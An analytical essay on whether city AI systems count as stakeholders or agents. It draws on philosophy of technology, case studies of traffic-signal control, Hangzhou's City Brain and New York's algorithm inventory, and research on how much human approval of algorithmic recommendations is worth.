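In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), the French thinker Bruno Latour defines an actor as anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs. One of his examples is the speed bump, which does part of a police officer's job. It makes drivers slow down to protect their suspension, whereas a sign relies on their concern for other people's safety.

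A city brain is an actor by Latour's standard, but so is a dashboard if officials behave differently because of it. His view therefore can't support a contrast between active AI and passive smart technology. Latour also wanted to trace how people and objects produce an outcome together, and he rejected the idea that objects do things instead of people.

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a design can settle a public dispute. His most famous example is a set of low bridges over parkways on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses reportedly ordered so that buses could not pass beneath them. This would have kept out poor and Black New Yorkers, who were less likely to own cars. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, partly because the authorities barred buses from the parkways anyway.

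The same essay gives the less famous example of a mechanical tomato harvester that suited only large farms. After its introduction, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think that anyone had plotted this. The case is a good model for city software because it shows that a machine can benefit one group over another without having aims of its own and without its designers intending the result. But it gives no reason to call the harvester a stakeholder in farming.

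Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend the idea of artificial moral agents. They set three criteria for an agent: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity), it can change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and it can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). Whether something meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to describe.

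Whether the traffic-signal system SCATS counts as an agent depends on the level at which it is described. It responds to passing cars, and it can move to the next phase when its timer runs out, even on an empty road. To a driver who sees only the lights, it also seems to change its rules, because the same queue gets a longer green at nine o'clock than at seven. An engineer who can read the software sees one fixed rule for recalculating the green times. SCATS is therefore an agent at the driver's level but may not be one at the engineer's.

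Floridi and Sanders define an agent as good if all its actions respect a threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose a city limits traffic-light cycles to 80 seconds for the sake of people waiting to cross. A program that ran even one 95-second cycle would be evil in this technical sense. The label is useful for identifying a program that needs correcting, but it depends on a limit that people chose.

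They also conclude that a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains their position by comparing artificial agents to dogs. A dog can cause damage or save a life, and people correct it without holding it morally responsible. Similarly, people can hold an artificial agent accountable by modifying or deleting it. Of the three theories, this is the easiest for machines to satisfy, and it doesn't require them to have interests.

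### The people with something at stake

The simplest objection to calling an AI system a stakeholder is that it has nothing to gain or lose. Shahar Silbershatz, who runs a firm that researches corporate reputations, makes this objection in an essay for Page, an association of communications executives. The essay is about whether companies should treat chatbots as stakeholders, given that people consult them about companies. Silbershatz calls this a "category error" because even a software agent that completes tasks without supervision is carrying out someone else's intention and has "no skin in the game".

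Silbershatz assumes that a stakeholder must both affect a company and be affected by it. Freeman's broader definition requires only one of the two, so anyone who accepts it can reply that an AI system that affects a city is a stakeholder in it. But a heatwave that affects the city would then be a stakeholder too.

Even if an AI system has no stake in a city, someone behind it usually does, so a list of stakeholders that included the system but omitted its supplier would be worse than no list. Suppose a city brain speeds up car journeys but makes pedestrians wait longer at crossings. The mayor may want shorter commutes before an election, and the supplier may want a success to show the next city.

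Calling an AI system a stakeholder can also shift blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Deborah Johnson objects to treating computers as independent moral agents because this disconnects them from the people who create and use them. It then becomes harder to establish who should deal with a faulty system or make amends for the harm. A family that loses its place on a housing list needs to know which official can restore it. Telling them that several stakeholders, including software, shaped the outcome does not identify that official.

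Philosophers generally require three things for moral responsibility: a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to know and consider the consequences, and the freedom to act otherwise. Housing software meets the first condition. Most philosophers deny that current computers are moral agents in the sense required for responsibility, and some add that punishing something that cannot suffer is pointless.

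### Replies to these objections

Cugurullo and colleagues partly answer the objection about blame. They write that the position of urban AI "is not accidental", because people's political decisions put it there. In an essay for The Conversation about the same research, Cugurullo argues that AI is not getting out of control and that people are "willingly ceding" some of their decision-making to machines. Anyone who accepts this can't use the machine as an excuse. But this account also makes the system sound more like a delegate, which holds powers that somebody else gave it and could take back.

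Both texts also describe autonomy as zero-sum, with AI gaining what people lose. Research on public administration suggests that the autonomy some people lose often goes to other people. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, studied the automation of decisions such as student loans and speeding fines. Officials who had dealt with individual cases lost much of their discretion, and responsibility moved to the managers and computer experts who turned the law into software. If a city automates its permits, the planning officer's judgement may likewise pass to whoever configures the system.

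Another reply is that the people behind a system may be unable to predict or control what it does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the less people can control a machine, the less fair it is to blame them for its behaviour, and he called the result a "responsibility gap". Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people contributed to a failure. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, contributing to three deaths. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, bad interface design and a weak response to accident reports, and could not easily blame one person.

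Floridi and Sanders take such difficulties as a reason to deal with the artificial agent directly. Deleting a dangerous program stops it from doing more harm, but a person has to decide to delete it, and the deletion compensates nobody. These difficulties give a city good reason to settle who will answer for a system before switching it on, but they don't justify listing the system among the parties who might answer.

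A defender of the label could also compare a signal program to a company, which everybody accepts as a stakeholder even though it is not conscious. Unlike the program, though, a company has owners and employees who gain or lose with it, and assets that a court can take. Giving a program property and legal duties would make the comparison closer, but its interests might still be those of whoever benefited from the property.

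The philosopher Brey (2014) recognises the influence of artifacts without calling them agents. Brey uses the term "moral factor" for any component with moral implications in a network of people and things. A speed bump, a low bridge and a city brain can all be moral factors. The term is compatible with everything Latour and Winner observed about the effects of objects, but leaves responsibility with the people in the network.

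### Agency as Finnish planners see it

Raymond, Nummi and colleagues (2025), in *Uses, opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in participatory urban planning*, start from the idea of relational agency. On this view, an AI's agency emerges from its interactions with people, other systems and its surroundings, and is not solely a property of the AI. A program that summarises residents' comments might have much more agency in an office where planners read only the summary than in one where they read every comment.

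The researchers ran a Delphi study, a method that collects opinions in rounds and shows participants the group's results to see where views converge. In April and May 2024 they invited planning teams from all 53 Finnish municipalities with more than 20,000 inhabitants, and received 34 responses from 16 of them. Thirteen planners then joined an online focus group, and ten of them completed a final survey.

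The survey covered three kinds of AI: analytical AI, which finds patterns in data; generative AI, which produces text and images; and "humanised" AI, which would recognise and influence emotions and is not yet fully developed. The planners were already using the first two to support their decisions by summarising feedback, analysing noise and wind, and sketching what an area might look like.

Ninety-seven per cent of respondents agreed that AI could help planners analyse data from public participation. Only 51.5 per cent agreed that it could help local decision-makers reach informed decisions about land-use plans, while a third were neutral and 15.2 per cent disagreed. In open answers, some respondents listed decision-making as an inappropriate use of analytical AI. More than half named unintentional errors as a risk of generative AI. The focus group was divided about using AI for planning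 itself, and participants did not want plans based on training data from other cultures, which might not suit Finland.

The study shows that planners who welcome AI for analysis can be much less sure about using it to guide decisions. But the group surveyed was small, and 78 per cent of respondents had no experience of using AI in participatory planning. The study measured relational agency by asking about uses, opportunities and risks. It did not observe planners working with AI or follow a decision from draft to vote, so it cannot show that AI had agency in any particular plan.

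The concept is more useful to the stakeholder debate than the percentages. If agency arises between a planner and a program, it makes little sense to credit it to the program alone by calling the program an "active stakeholder." A city would have to describe how the office uses the program before it could say how much influence the program has.

### What is left of the claim

An AI system can still be a stakeholder in the sense that it can affect whether a city meets its objectives. Because it can do so in ways that nobody chose case by case, anyone studying how that city is governed should count it as a separate influence. This fits the first half of Freeman's definition, if "individual" is stretched to include a program. Being a stakeholder in this sense does not give the system a right to a hearing or a vote, because those rights protect parties who can lose something.

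"Instrument" describes a traffic signal on a fixed schedule well. "Delegate" is a better word for an adaptive signal, because the engineer chose a rule and may be surprised by what it produces. The word also raises the question of whether the person who handed over the power had the right to do so. But a human delegate can understand instructions, object to them and answer for ignoring them, so a city that calls a system its delegate needs to name a person who will do those things.

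Calling an AI system a "stakeholder" is useful only when the system has influence that nobody delegated to it. For example, a works department might follow a program's road-repair ranking without checking it. Calling that program a "delegate" would be wrong, and calling it an "instrument" would falsely suggest that the engineers are in control. Listing it as a participant would at least prompt someone to ask how much it decides.

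Latour's "actor" and Brey's "moral factor" are better terms for an official document, because they would prompt the same question without implying that the program has a stake. A city that prefers "stakeholder" could record, for each system, who set its objective, who supplies it, who gains from it and who can switch it off. For the road ranking, the entry would include the engineer who wrote the formula, the company that sells the software and the head of the works department who signs the list.

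## What city systems decide today

For decades, software has retimed traffic lights without human approval. Planning software mostly makes proposals, and office software mostly handles drafting, sorting and answering questions, though a few older programs in city offices decide residents' cases unless someone intervenes. How much a system decides depends on who sets its objective, who can carry out its choices and who can reject them.

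### Traffic signals and what they count

Max-pressure control is a simple rule by which a junction can run itself. Engineers first worked out the idea for data networks, where packets queue much as cars do, and Pravin Varaiya of the University of California, Berkeley, set out a version for road junctions in 2013. A movement is a path through the junction, such as north to south. Every few seconds the controller does the following:

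1. It counts the vehicles waiting to make each movement.
2. It subtracts the vehicles already queuing on the road that the movement leads into.
3. It multiplies the difference by the rate at which vehicles can get through on green, which gives the movement's pressure.
4. It adds up the pressures of movements that can safely go together, and gives green to the group with the highest total.

Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go north-south and 8 to go east-west. The roads ahead are empty, and cars get through at the same rate in both directions, so the rate doesn't affect the comparison. The pressures are 12 − 0 = 12 and 8 − 0 = 8, so north-south gets the green. If 6 cars were already queuing on the road ahead of the north-south traffic, its pressure would fall to 6 and east-west would get the green instead, because there is little use in sending cars to the back of another queue.

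Now suppose the roads ahead are empty again, but one of the 8 east-west vehicles is a bus carrying 40 people. A rule that counts vehicles still favours north-south by 12 to 8. If each car carries one person, a rule that counts people favours east-west by 47 to 12. Six people on the bus would be enough to change the result. Whether to count vehicles or people is therefore a choice about public transport policy.

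Varaiya proved that, under idealised conditions, max-pressure control keeps queues from growing without limit whenever any timing plan could do so. The method needs no demand forecast. The proof is about how much traffic gets through and doesn't address fairness. A single car on a side street could wait for as long as the main road had the longer queue, so a city using the rule would want to cap the longest wait. The calculation also leaves out pedestrians unless someone adds them.

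A system called Midtown in Motion has been choosing traffic signal timings in Midtown Manhattan since July 2011. NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's yearly inventory, describes how it works. Radio sensors record how long vehicles take to cross the area between 34th and 57th Streets and First and Ninth Avenues. The software classes congestion as light, moderate, moderate-heavy or heavy, then picks the timing for the avenues. The city's stated aim is better flow for all modes of transport, but the sensors measure only motor vehicles. Although the software is called the Adaptive Control Decision Support System, its choice takes effect unless an employee overrides it.

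### Tongzhou's signals and the evidence for them

Tongzhou is a fast-growing district that Beijing calls its subcentre. It has replaced fixed-time lights, which ran each junction separately, with a connected system that retimes them from camera counts of the traffic. U4SSC's *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)*, a 2026 case study that accompanies Geray's guide to autonomous cities, describes three modes of control:

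- Off-peak, each junction adjusts its own timing to the traffic there.
- Between off-peak and peak hours, a "segmented green wave" links neighbouring lights, so that a driver who has stopped once can pass through the next three or four junctions.
- At peak hours, the system adjusts all the lights in a region together and diverts traffic at the region's edge.

Average vehicle speed in the city rose by 15.6 per cent after the change, and average travel time on main urban roads fell by 32.5 per cent. These are large improvements, but the case study compares the district only with its own past. Tongzhou was building rapidly, and a new road or a shift in where people worked could also have changed the speeds. If traffic in a similar district that kept its old signals had sped up by 6 per cent over the same months, the new signals could account for only about 10 of the 15.6 percentage points.

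The two figures must also describe different journeys. On a fixed route, cutting travel time by 32.5 per cent means raising average speed by 48 per cent (1 ÷ 0.675 = 1.48), while a 15.6 per cent rise in speed would cut travel time by only 13.5 per cent. The main roads therefore seem to have gained much more than the network as a whole. That is plausible for a system that coordinates main roads, but the figures don't show what happened on side streets, or to the drivers the system turned away at the edge of the region at rush hour.

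Two of the four lead authors work for city bodies, the command centre of Beijing's urban management bureau and the Beijing Big Data Centre. They had access to people and records that outsiders would struggle to get, but they also had an interest in a good result. They concede that data collection could be more complete and accurate, and that the system could handle special situations more flexibly.

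According to U4SSC, Tongzhou's system changes traffic lights automatically to relieve vehicle congestion. U4SSC doesn't identify anyone who could override the lights. The system certainly makes the decisions of a traffic operator, but it is unclear whether an operator is still watching, which is the difference between two of Geray's levels.

### Vienna's pedestrian lights

Vienna has used AI to detect pedestrians, whom vehicle counts leave out. At some pedestrian lights, a camera recognises that somebody wants to cross and requests a green light, as a push button would. In *Urban (Dis)articulations in Assembling Smart City Vienna*, a doctoral thesis in the social study of technology, Sepehr (2023) examines how experts designed and tested these cameras and processors, and which alternatives they considered or overlooked.

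The city could instead give pedestrians a green light in every cycle, which requires no camera. The camera makes sense if the city wants to stop cars only when somebody is there, so the design already contains a judgement about whose waiting matters. The software has little power, because it only decides whether a person counts as wanting to cross, while the signal's existing timing rules determine when the request is granted. But if the camera fails to recognise somebody, the signal receives no request, whereas a button works for anyone who can reach it.

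Tongzhou and Vienna both use AI that changes traffic lights without waiting for human approval, but their sensors detect different road users. A city that buys the more capable system could therefore serve pedestrians worse.

More flexible software would not remove this choice. In a January 2026 briefing, the American Planning Association describes how an AI agent could retime signals "within established safety and policy guardrails" by picking the action that best fits a set of goals under current conditions, then monitoring the effect. Such an agent would have more freedom over means than a fixed rule allows, but somebody would still have to tell it how much priority to give a full bus.

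### Hangzhou's City Brain, from traffic to version 3.0

Hangzhou's City Brain, which Jian Wang helped to launch as a traffic project in 2016, has expanded far beyond traffic. Jingning Zhu described three stages in the city's press in April 2025. Version 1.0 provided digital tools for traffic, urban governance and the pandemic. Version 2.0 set up a digital framework for running a very large city, and the current system covers 25 areas of use and monitors 475 indicators of the city's health. Version 3.0, which Hangzhou had just announced, is meant to turn the platform into an "urban intelligent entity".

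On this account, an intelligent entity perceives its surroundings, makes autonomous decisions through learned algorithms and acts on its own initiative. Monitoring 475 indicators is sensing and interpreting, which a dashboard also does, so the claim of autonomy depends on Zhu's two examples, both of which are assistants that people consult.

The first, Hangzhou Sweet Dream, answers questions about sleep and mental health and is modelled on a leading local sleep specialist. It handles 17,000 consultations a day, while human experts handle 10,000 a year in person. Its reported accuracy is 90 per cent, but the article doesn't explain what that measures. If it means that one consultation in ten is wrong, that is about 1,700 a day. The second, Hangzhou Civic Star, belongs to the Civil Affairs Bureau and has cut the average consultation from ten minutes to under one.

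These services are useful and operate on a very large scale, but none of these examples shows software exercising a department's authority. The software does work that a doctor or a clerk used to do in conversation. Its advice about sleep takes effect only if the user follows it, and it answers questions about a benefit more quickly without deciding whether to grant the benefit.

Other writers document narrower and older powers. Tiwari's example is controlling traffic lights to clear a path for an ambulance. The strongest case of automated power over individuals in Hangzhou probably dates from February 2020, when the city introduced a health code on residents' phones. The software behind it looked much less like an intelligent entity than a chatbot does, but it decided far more. It sorted people into green, yellow and red, and guards at stations and housing compounds checked the colour before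 letting anyone through. A resident with the wrong colour had to persuade an official to change it.

Tongzhou is developing in the same direction as Hangzhou. U4SSC reports that the district's platform is gradually becoming its "city brain" as more departments feed data into it.

### Plans drawn up by software

Land-use planning is a harder test for AI than controlling traffic lights, because a plan stays in place for decades and nobody can measure its results within hours. Yu Zheng and colleagues at Tsinghua University published the best-known attempt to automate land-use planning in 2023. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns to choose actions that raise the score.

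Their program represents a neighbourhood as a graph, a set of points joined by lines that show which plots, roads and junctions touch. It places facilities such as schools and parks one at a time, then lays out roads. Its score, or reward, is based on the 15-minute city, where people can reach everyday services on foot or by bicycle. The score rises when homes are close to services, when green space covers more of the neighbourhood and when the road network works better. The program's plans beat those of human experts on these measures. The researchers also tried having people supply the concept while the program worked out the layout, which saved a great deal of time.

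The result is real but narrow, because the program had trained on the measures that decided the contest, while a human planner normally also considers who owns the land, what the neighbours will accept and what the scheme will cost. Which plan wins also depends on how the goals are weighted. Suppose one plan scores 0.9 for services and 0.5 for green space, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the two goals count equally, the second plan wins by 0.75 to 0.70. If services make up four-fifths of the score, the first wins by 0.82 to 0.72. People have to choose the weights, and the program can then find the best plan for those weights.

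Members of the same group later found such models too limited. In *Urban planning in the era of large language models*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that small models trained on one task's data cover few aspects of planning and transfer poorly to other tasks. They propose a three-stage workflow. A language model discusses concepts with planners and drafts the written brief, an image model turns the brief into layouts, and software agents simulate residents so that planners can estimate how people would use the place.

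Zheng and colleagues gave versions of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, questions from the qualifying examination for professional planners. The largest version outperformed the top 10 per cent of human candidates on difficult questions about planning concepts. This suggests that language models know enough to help planners, and newer models are considerably stronger, so knowledge of planning theory is unlikely to be what limits them. But deciding where a bus depot should go takes much more than passing an examination. The researchers call the system an "intelligent assistant" and want planners to correct its biases, such as a bias towards the regions that dominate its training data.

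The most recent survey of the field, *Generative AI in urban science and practice* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Cities* in August, takes the same position. It describes tools that help people observe, model and support decisions about cities, with strong evidence for some uses and thin evidence for others. It argues that the value of these tools depends less on technical novelty than on honest evaluation, testing in context and keeping human judgement and accountability at the centre. Three of its authors also worked on the 2025 article, so the two are not independent. Their caution still carries weight, because they build such systems and have every reason to be optimistic.

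New York's Department of City Planning reported one AI tool for 2025, Voice to Vision, which it developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Planners set the themes, and language models tag residents' comments by place and theme and draft summaries that link back to the original comments. Staff review all of this before publication and can reject any tag or summary. The software cannot draw lines on the map. The department has used it for two neighbourhood plans, in Jamaica and on White Plains Road. The Finnish planners whom Raymond and colleagues surveyed were using AI for much the same job.

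### What New York's agencies let software do

New York is one of the few cities that publish exactly which algorithms their agencies use, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). A local law requires agencies to report tools that use machine learning or similar analysis to make or assist decisions affecting the public. For 2025, 19 of the 58 agencies taking part reported 86 tools, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022.

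This year the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation asked agencies for the first time how much autonomy each tool has. The four autonomy labels roughly follow the steps in Geray's guide.

| Label | What the tool may do | Number of tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Nothing by itself; staff use or ignore its output | 40 | Scores for each building's fire risk |
| Supervised | Act once an employee gives permission | 23 | Cameras that pick out illegally loud vehicles |
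| Monitored | Act unless an employee overrides it | 11 | Midtown's traffic signals |
| Fully autonomous | Act without any employee | 12 | Live captions for public meetings |

The fully autonomous tools in the bottom row are the least dramatic, despite their label. Of the 12, five caption or transcribe speech, two translate web pages, three are chatbots, one detects floods from road cameras and one shows pupils their chances of getting into a high school. None decides anybody's case. The city's instructions to agencies give the example of a chatbot that would, by receiving the documents for a permit application and issuing a determination "without review by city staff", but no agency reported having one.

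The monitored tools have more power. Homebase is a programme that tries to keep households out of homeless shelters. Since 2012, applicants have answered questions about things such as evictions, past shelter stays, pregnancy and work, and each answer earns points. Those with enough points are eligible for full services, including financial help and case management, and the others get brief services. Researchers working with the city based the original point values on records of earlier applicants, and the city updated the values in 2023.

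Caseworkers can override only a limited number of scores, and each override needs a supervisor's permission. The city set these limits because research had shown that staff could not accurately predict which households would end up in a shelter. The limits may well send help to more of the right families, but they also mean that a family a few points short depends on a caseworker who is willing to ask for an override and has one left. The questionnaire is a decision-maker by the test of whether choices take effect unless a person steps in.

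New York matches children to schools, from nursery classes to high school, using a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each child first applies to the family's top choice. A school with too many applicants keeps those who rank highest under its admission rules, which may include a lottery number, and rejects the rest. The rejected children apply to the next school on their lists, where they can displace a child who was holding a seat. No seat is final until every child has a match or has run out of choices.

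Say Ana is holding the last seat at her first-choice school when Ben, rejected elsewhere, applies there with a better lottery number. Ben takes the seat, and Ana moves on to her second choice. The program worked this out from the families' preferences and the priorities the school system set, and no official decided against Ana. The outcome matters a great deal to a family, but the program has almost no discretion over it, so a complaint about the outcome is usually a complaint about the admission rules.

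Most tools lower on the scale leave a person with a real choice. The noise cameras record loud vehicles and try to read their number plates, and staff check each recording before anyone issues a summons. In December 2025 the Civic Engagement Commission used a program called Panelot to help choose residents for the assemblies in its participatory budget. The commission sets quotas, such as 47 to 53 women on a panel of 100. The program then lists panels that meet these quotas and gives each a probability, to raise the chances of the volunteers least likely to be picked. The software helps determine who takes part in a decision, under a standard of fairness that people can inspect.

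A label can still understate a tool's influence. The child welfare agency can give an extra quality review to about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 investigations a year, and a model ranks the cases by the likelihood of severe harm to a child. The agency labels the model informative, which should mean that employees are free to disregard it. But the reviewers and investigators receive the cases selected through the ranking and never see the scores.

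The inventory has other limits. Agencies choose their own labels, and two of them labeled the same video-captioning software differently. The law also leaves out dashboards and programs that only apply fixed criteria. An online form that rejected benefit applicants under rules in state law would not appear, even if it turned away thousands of people. New York's list is therefore good evidence of what the city lets AI do, but weaker evidence of how much it has automated.

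### AI agents in city offices

The newest products are AI agents. *Beyond Generation* (2026), from NASCIO, the association of American states' chief information officers, distinguishes them from generative AI, which produces text, images or code when prompted. Agents can plan, decide and carry out several steps without human intervention, and they remember earlier interactions. Harvard Kennedy School's *The Agentic City* describes a hypothetical city where agents guide residents through permits from start to finish and route requests between departments, while public employees concentrate on problems that need their expertise.

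AI agents have so far taken over some routine help-desk work. Since 2023, a chatbot called Eureka! has been the first to respond when staff or parents contact the New York school system's technical support. Following prewritten scripts, it can reset a password, open a ticket, check on one or supply information. It receives about 1,500 calls and 300 online enquiries a day, and completes about 30 per cent of the calls and 10 per cent of the enquiries by itself, or roughly 480 requests a day. Callers can ask for a person at any time, and a mistake in resetting a password is easy to correct.

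Guidance on agentic AI focuses on who is responsible for it. Cressman's (2026) *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, written at the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, sets out four principles for state and local agencies. An agency should define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and an owner, minimise known risks, and keep an accessible audit trail. The playbook has separate guides for agents that serve staff and agents that deal with the public. This distinction is sensible because an employee may catch a staff-facing agent's mistakes before they reach anyone else, while residents encounter a public-facing agent's mistakes directly.

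The federal government has shared the Urban Institute playbook with the agencies that pay cash assistance to poor families, to help them judge where AI would improve their work and "where human review remains essential". The principles fit that setting well. If an agent stopped a family's payments, the audit trail would show why, and the agent's owner would be the person who could restart them. But an agency can't use the principles to determine which decisions people should make, because an agent with a purpose, an owner and a perfect log could still be the wrong choice to control a family's income.

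### Capability or authorisation

For routine decisions, authorisation now limits city systems more than capability does. New York's inventory supports this. The programs with the most authority over residents are a points questionnaire from 2012 and a matching procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. The most capable software on the list, language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, edits social media posts, answers questions and summarises comments.

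There are good reasons for this arrangement. A city can test a questionnaire on past cases, publish how it awards points and explain to a family why their score was too low. A language model can handle a far wider range of cases, but its mistakes are harder to anticipate. The news site The Markup found that New York's MyCity chatbot, which opened in 2023 to advise businesses, told some of them in 2024 that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The city closed the chatbot in February 2026. It ran on models that are now well out of date, so its errors are poor evidence of what current ones would do. But they help show why an official might refuse to let any model issue permits until someone has measured how often it gets them wrong.

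Reliability of that kind depends partly on capability, but however good the software becomes, only people can decide how much reliability is enough. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1 permit in 200 and human officers wrongly refuse 1 in 100. A city might still keep the officers because applicants can argue with them, or it might switch to the program and spend the savings on faster appeals.

Some cities already let simple programs make official decisions. In 2018 Shenzhen introduced "approval in seconds," at first for new graduates applying to register as residents. Software compares the application with government records and issues the approval without an official handling the case. Any large city could do this kind of ordinary database matching, but Shenzhen also allowed the result to stand as the official decision.

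In planning, a program can already produce more layouts than a council could read, and it could rank them by any measure the council chose. Somebody would still have to decide how much park a neighbourhood should give up for a clinic. A council could authorise a program to make such trade-offs too, but that would hand over a decision that residents elected the council to make.

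## What human approval of a recommendation is worth

Some tools in New York's inventory act only after an employee gives permission. How much that permission is worth depends on how likely the employee is to reject a bad recommendation. If the employee would have approved the opposite recommendation just as readily, the system has in effect decided the case.

A signature alone doesn't show whether an official reviewed the recommendation, because one who studies the file for an hour and agrees with the program signs the same way as one who never opens it.

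### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied the same difficulty in companies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders formally control a board, for example, but top executives often run it, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but won't if the subordinate knows far more and the two want roughly the same thing.

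In one model, an official and an adviser face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates, and at least one would be a bad mistake. The official learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the adviser does so with probability e. An informed official picks their own preferred project, whatever the adviser proposes. An uninformed official accepts the adviser's proposal, because a blind choice could be worse. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The adviser's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e.

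Take a housing official with time to look properly into one file in five, and an adviser who is informed about nine in ten. Then E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, and the adviser's choice prevails with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.72. The official has formal authority over every file but real authority over a fifth of them. A smaller caseload or better training would raise E:

| Chance that the official is informed (E) | Official's own judgement prevails | Adviser's choice prevails | Neither is informed |
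|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Officials partly choose how much to find out, and they have less reason to investigate when their adviser is well informed. Let B be the value to the official of the best project, α the fraction of that value the official can expect from the adviser's preferred project, and e the probability that the adviser is informed. The official then gains (1 − αe)B by being informed rather than relying on the adviser. If α is 0.8, that gain is 0.6B when the adviser is informed half the time and 0.28B when the adviser is informed nine times in ten. So as a city's software improves, its officials have less reason to check it, and real authority can move to the software without any change in the rules.

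Overload and urgency have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it, because they have no time left to investigate. They also describe "contingent delegation", where the adviser goes ahead without approval and the boss can intervene later, but only at some loss. The boss therefore steps in only when the mistake is worse than that loss. New York's Homebase questionnaire works somewhat like this, since overriding a score requires a supervisor's permission, so small errors are likely to stand.

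### Where software fits the model badly

In the model, the adviser may recommend a project that isn't the best one for the official because it would advance the adviser's career or mean less work. A program has no career, although its supplier may profit from some of its recommendations. For software, α is better understood as how well the program's objective matches the city's. A program that ranks roads by traffic volume has a low α in a city that has promised every district the same standard, even if nobody gains from the mismatch.

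Human advisers also put in less effort when the boss supervises them closely, because they expect to be overruled. Aghion and Tirole treat this as a real drawback of close supervision and a reason to leave good staff alone. Software doesn't perform worse because someone checks its work. Checking it takes only the official's time, so the case for checking is stronger than it would be with a human subordinate.

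The calculation also assumes that an adviser who has learned nothing says so and recommends doing nothing, but scoring programs usually score every file. If an uninformed official accepts every recommendation, the program's recommendation prevails with probability 0.80 instead of 0.72, and in the extra 8 files in 100 it has no real information behind it. Language models make such cases harder to spot. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the fluent explanations accompanying their advice make it seem more credible.

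Finally, the official in the model gathers information independently. An official who knows a case only from the program's summary has no independent information, however carefully they read it, so the program's selection and framing of facts can influence the decision.

### Experiments with officials and citizens

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* reports that a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of work in aviation, medicine and the military found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot on their minds. Evidence from public offices is more mixed.

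The newest experiments involve language models and other AI advisers. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to American food assistance, cites a randomised trial in which caseworkers used a chatbot built on a language model. The chatbot could help them answer factual questions when it was accurate. That condition is important because caseworkers who need the chatbot probably can't always tell whether its answers are right.

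*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment that measured reliance more directly. Its 69 participants made a forecast for a municipal task, saw a recommended number and then gave a final forecast. In rounds with recommendations from two AI systems, one belonging to the organisation and one personal, they gave their own first forecast roughly a third of the weight. Somebody who began at 90 and saw both systems recommend 120 would finish at about 110. The official in Aghion and Tirole's model either overrules the adviser or gives in, whereas these participants mostly compromised, which an official deciding whether to refuse a permit can't do.

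In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published the best-known experiments on public-sector decisions, three studies run in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 citizens assessed teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Both groups followed it to a similar extent, so the study found no automation bias.

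The second study, with 904 citizens, repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The third study gave 1,345 civil servants a similar task and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud after using an algorithm to profile them (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025). The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

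The samples are large and the results deserve weight, but comparing an algorithm with a human expert only tests whether people trust the algorithm more. If they trusted both too much, the comparison would still show no automation bias.

Other research on Dutch officials suggests that they follow algorithmic advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Adding an explanation did not change their trust, which counts against cities' hope that explanations will make reviewers more careful. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials about the algorithmic tools they used and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was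 the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. However, interviews may understate deference, because few people will admit to approving recommendations without scrutiny.

Selective following weakens approval in a way that blind deference would not. Officers who reject advice that seems wrong to them will catch some of the system's errors, but they will let through the errors that match their own prejudices, which is where a second opinion would be most useful.

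### Policies that require human oversight

Many governments permit algorithms only if a person oversees them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022). Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that an official be able to override the software, and some require the official's involvement to be "meaningful".

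Green found two flaws in these policies. First, they rely on people to protect the public against an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility, which most research suggests people can't do reliably. Second, because governments assume that people can, the policies create a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a system that it would otherwise have rejected, and when the system does harm, the vendor and the policymakers who chose it can blame the official who approved the recommendation.

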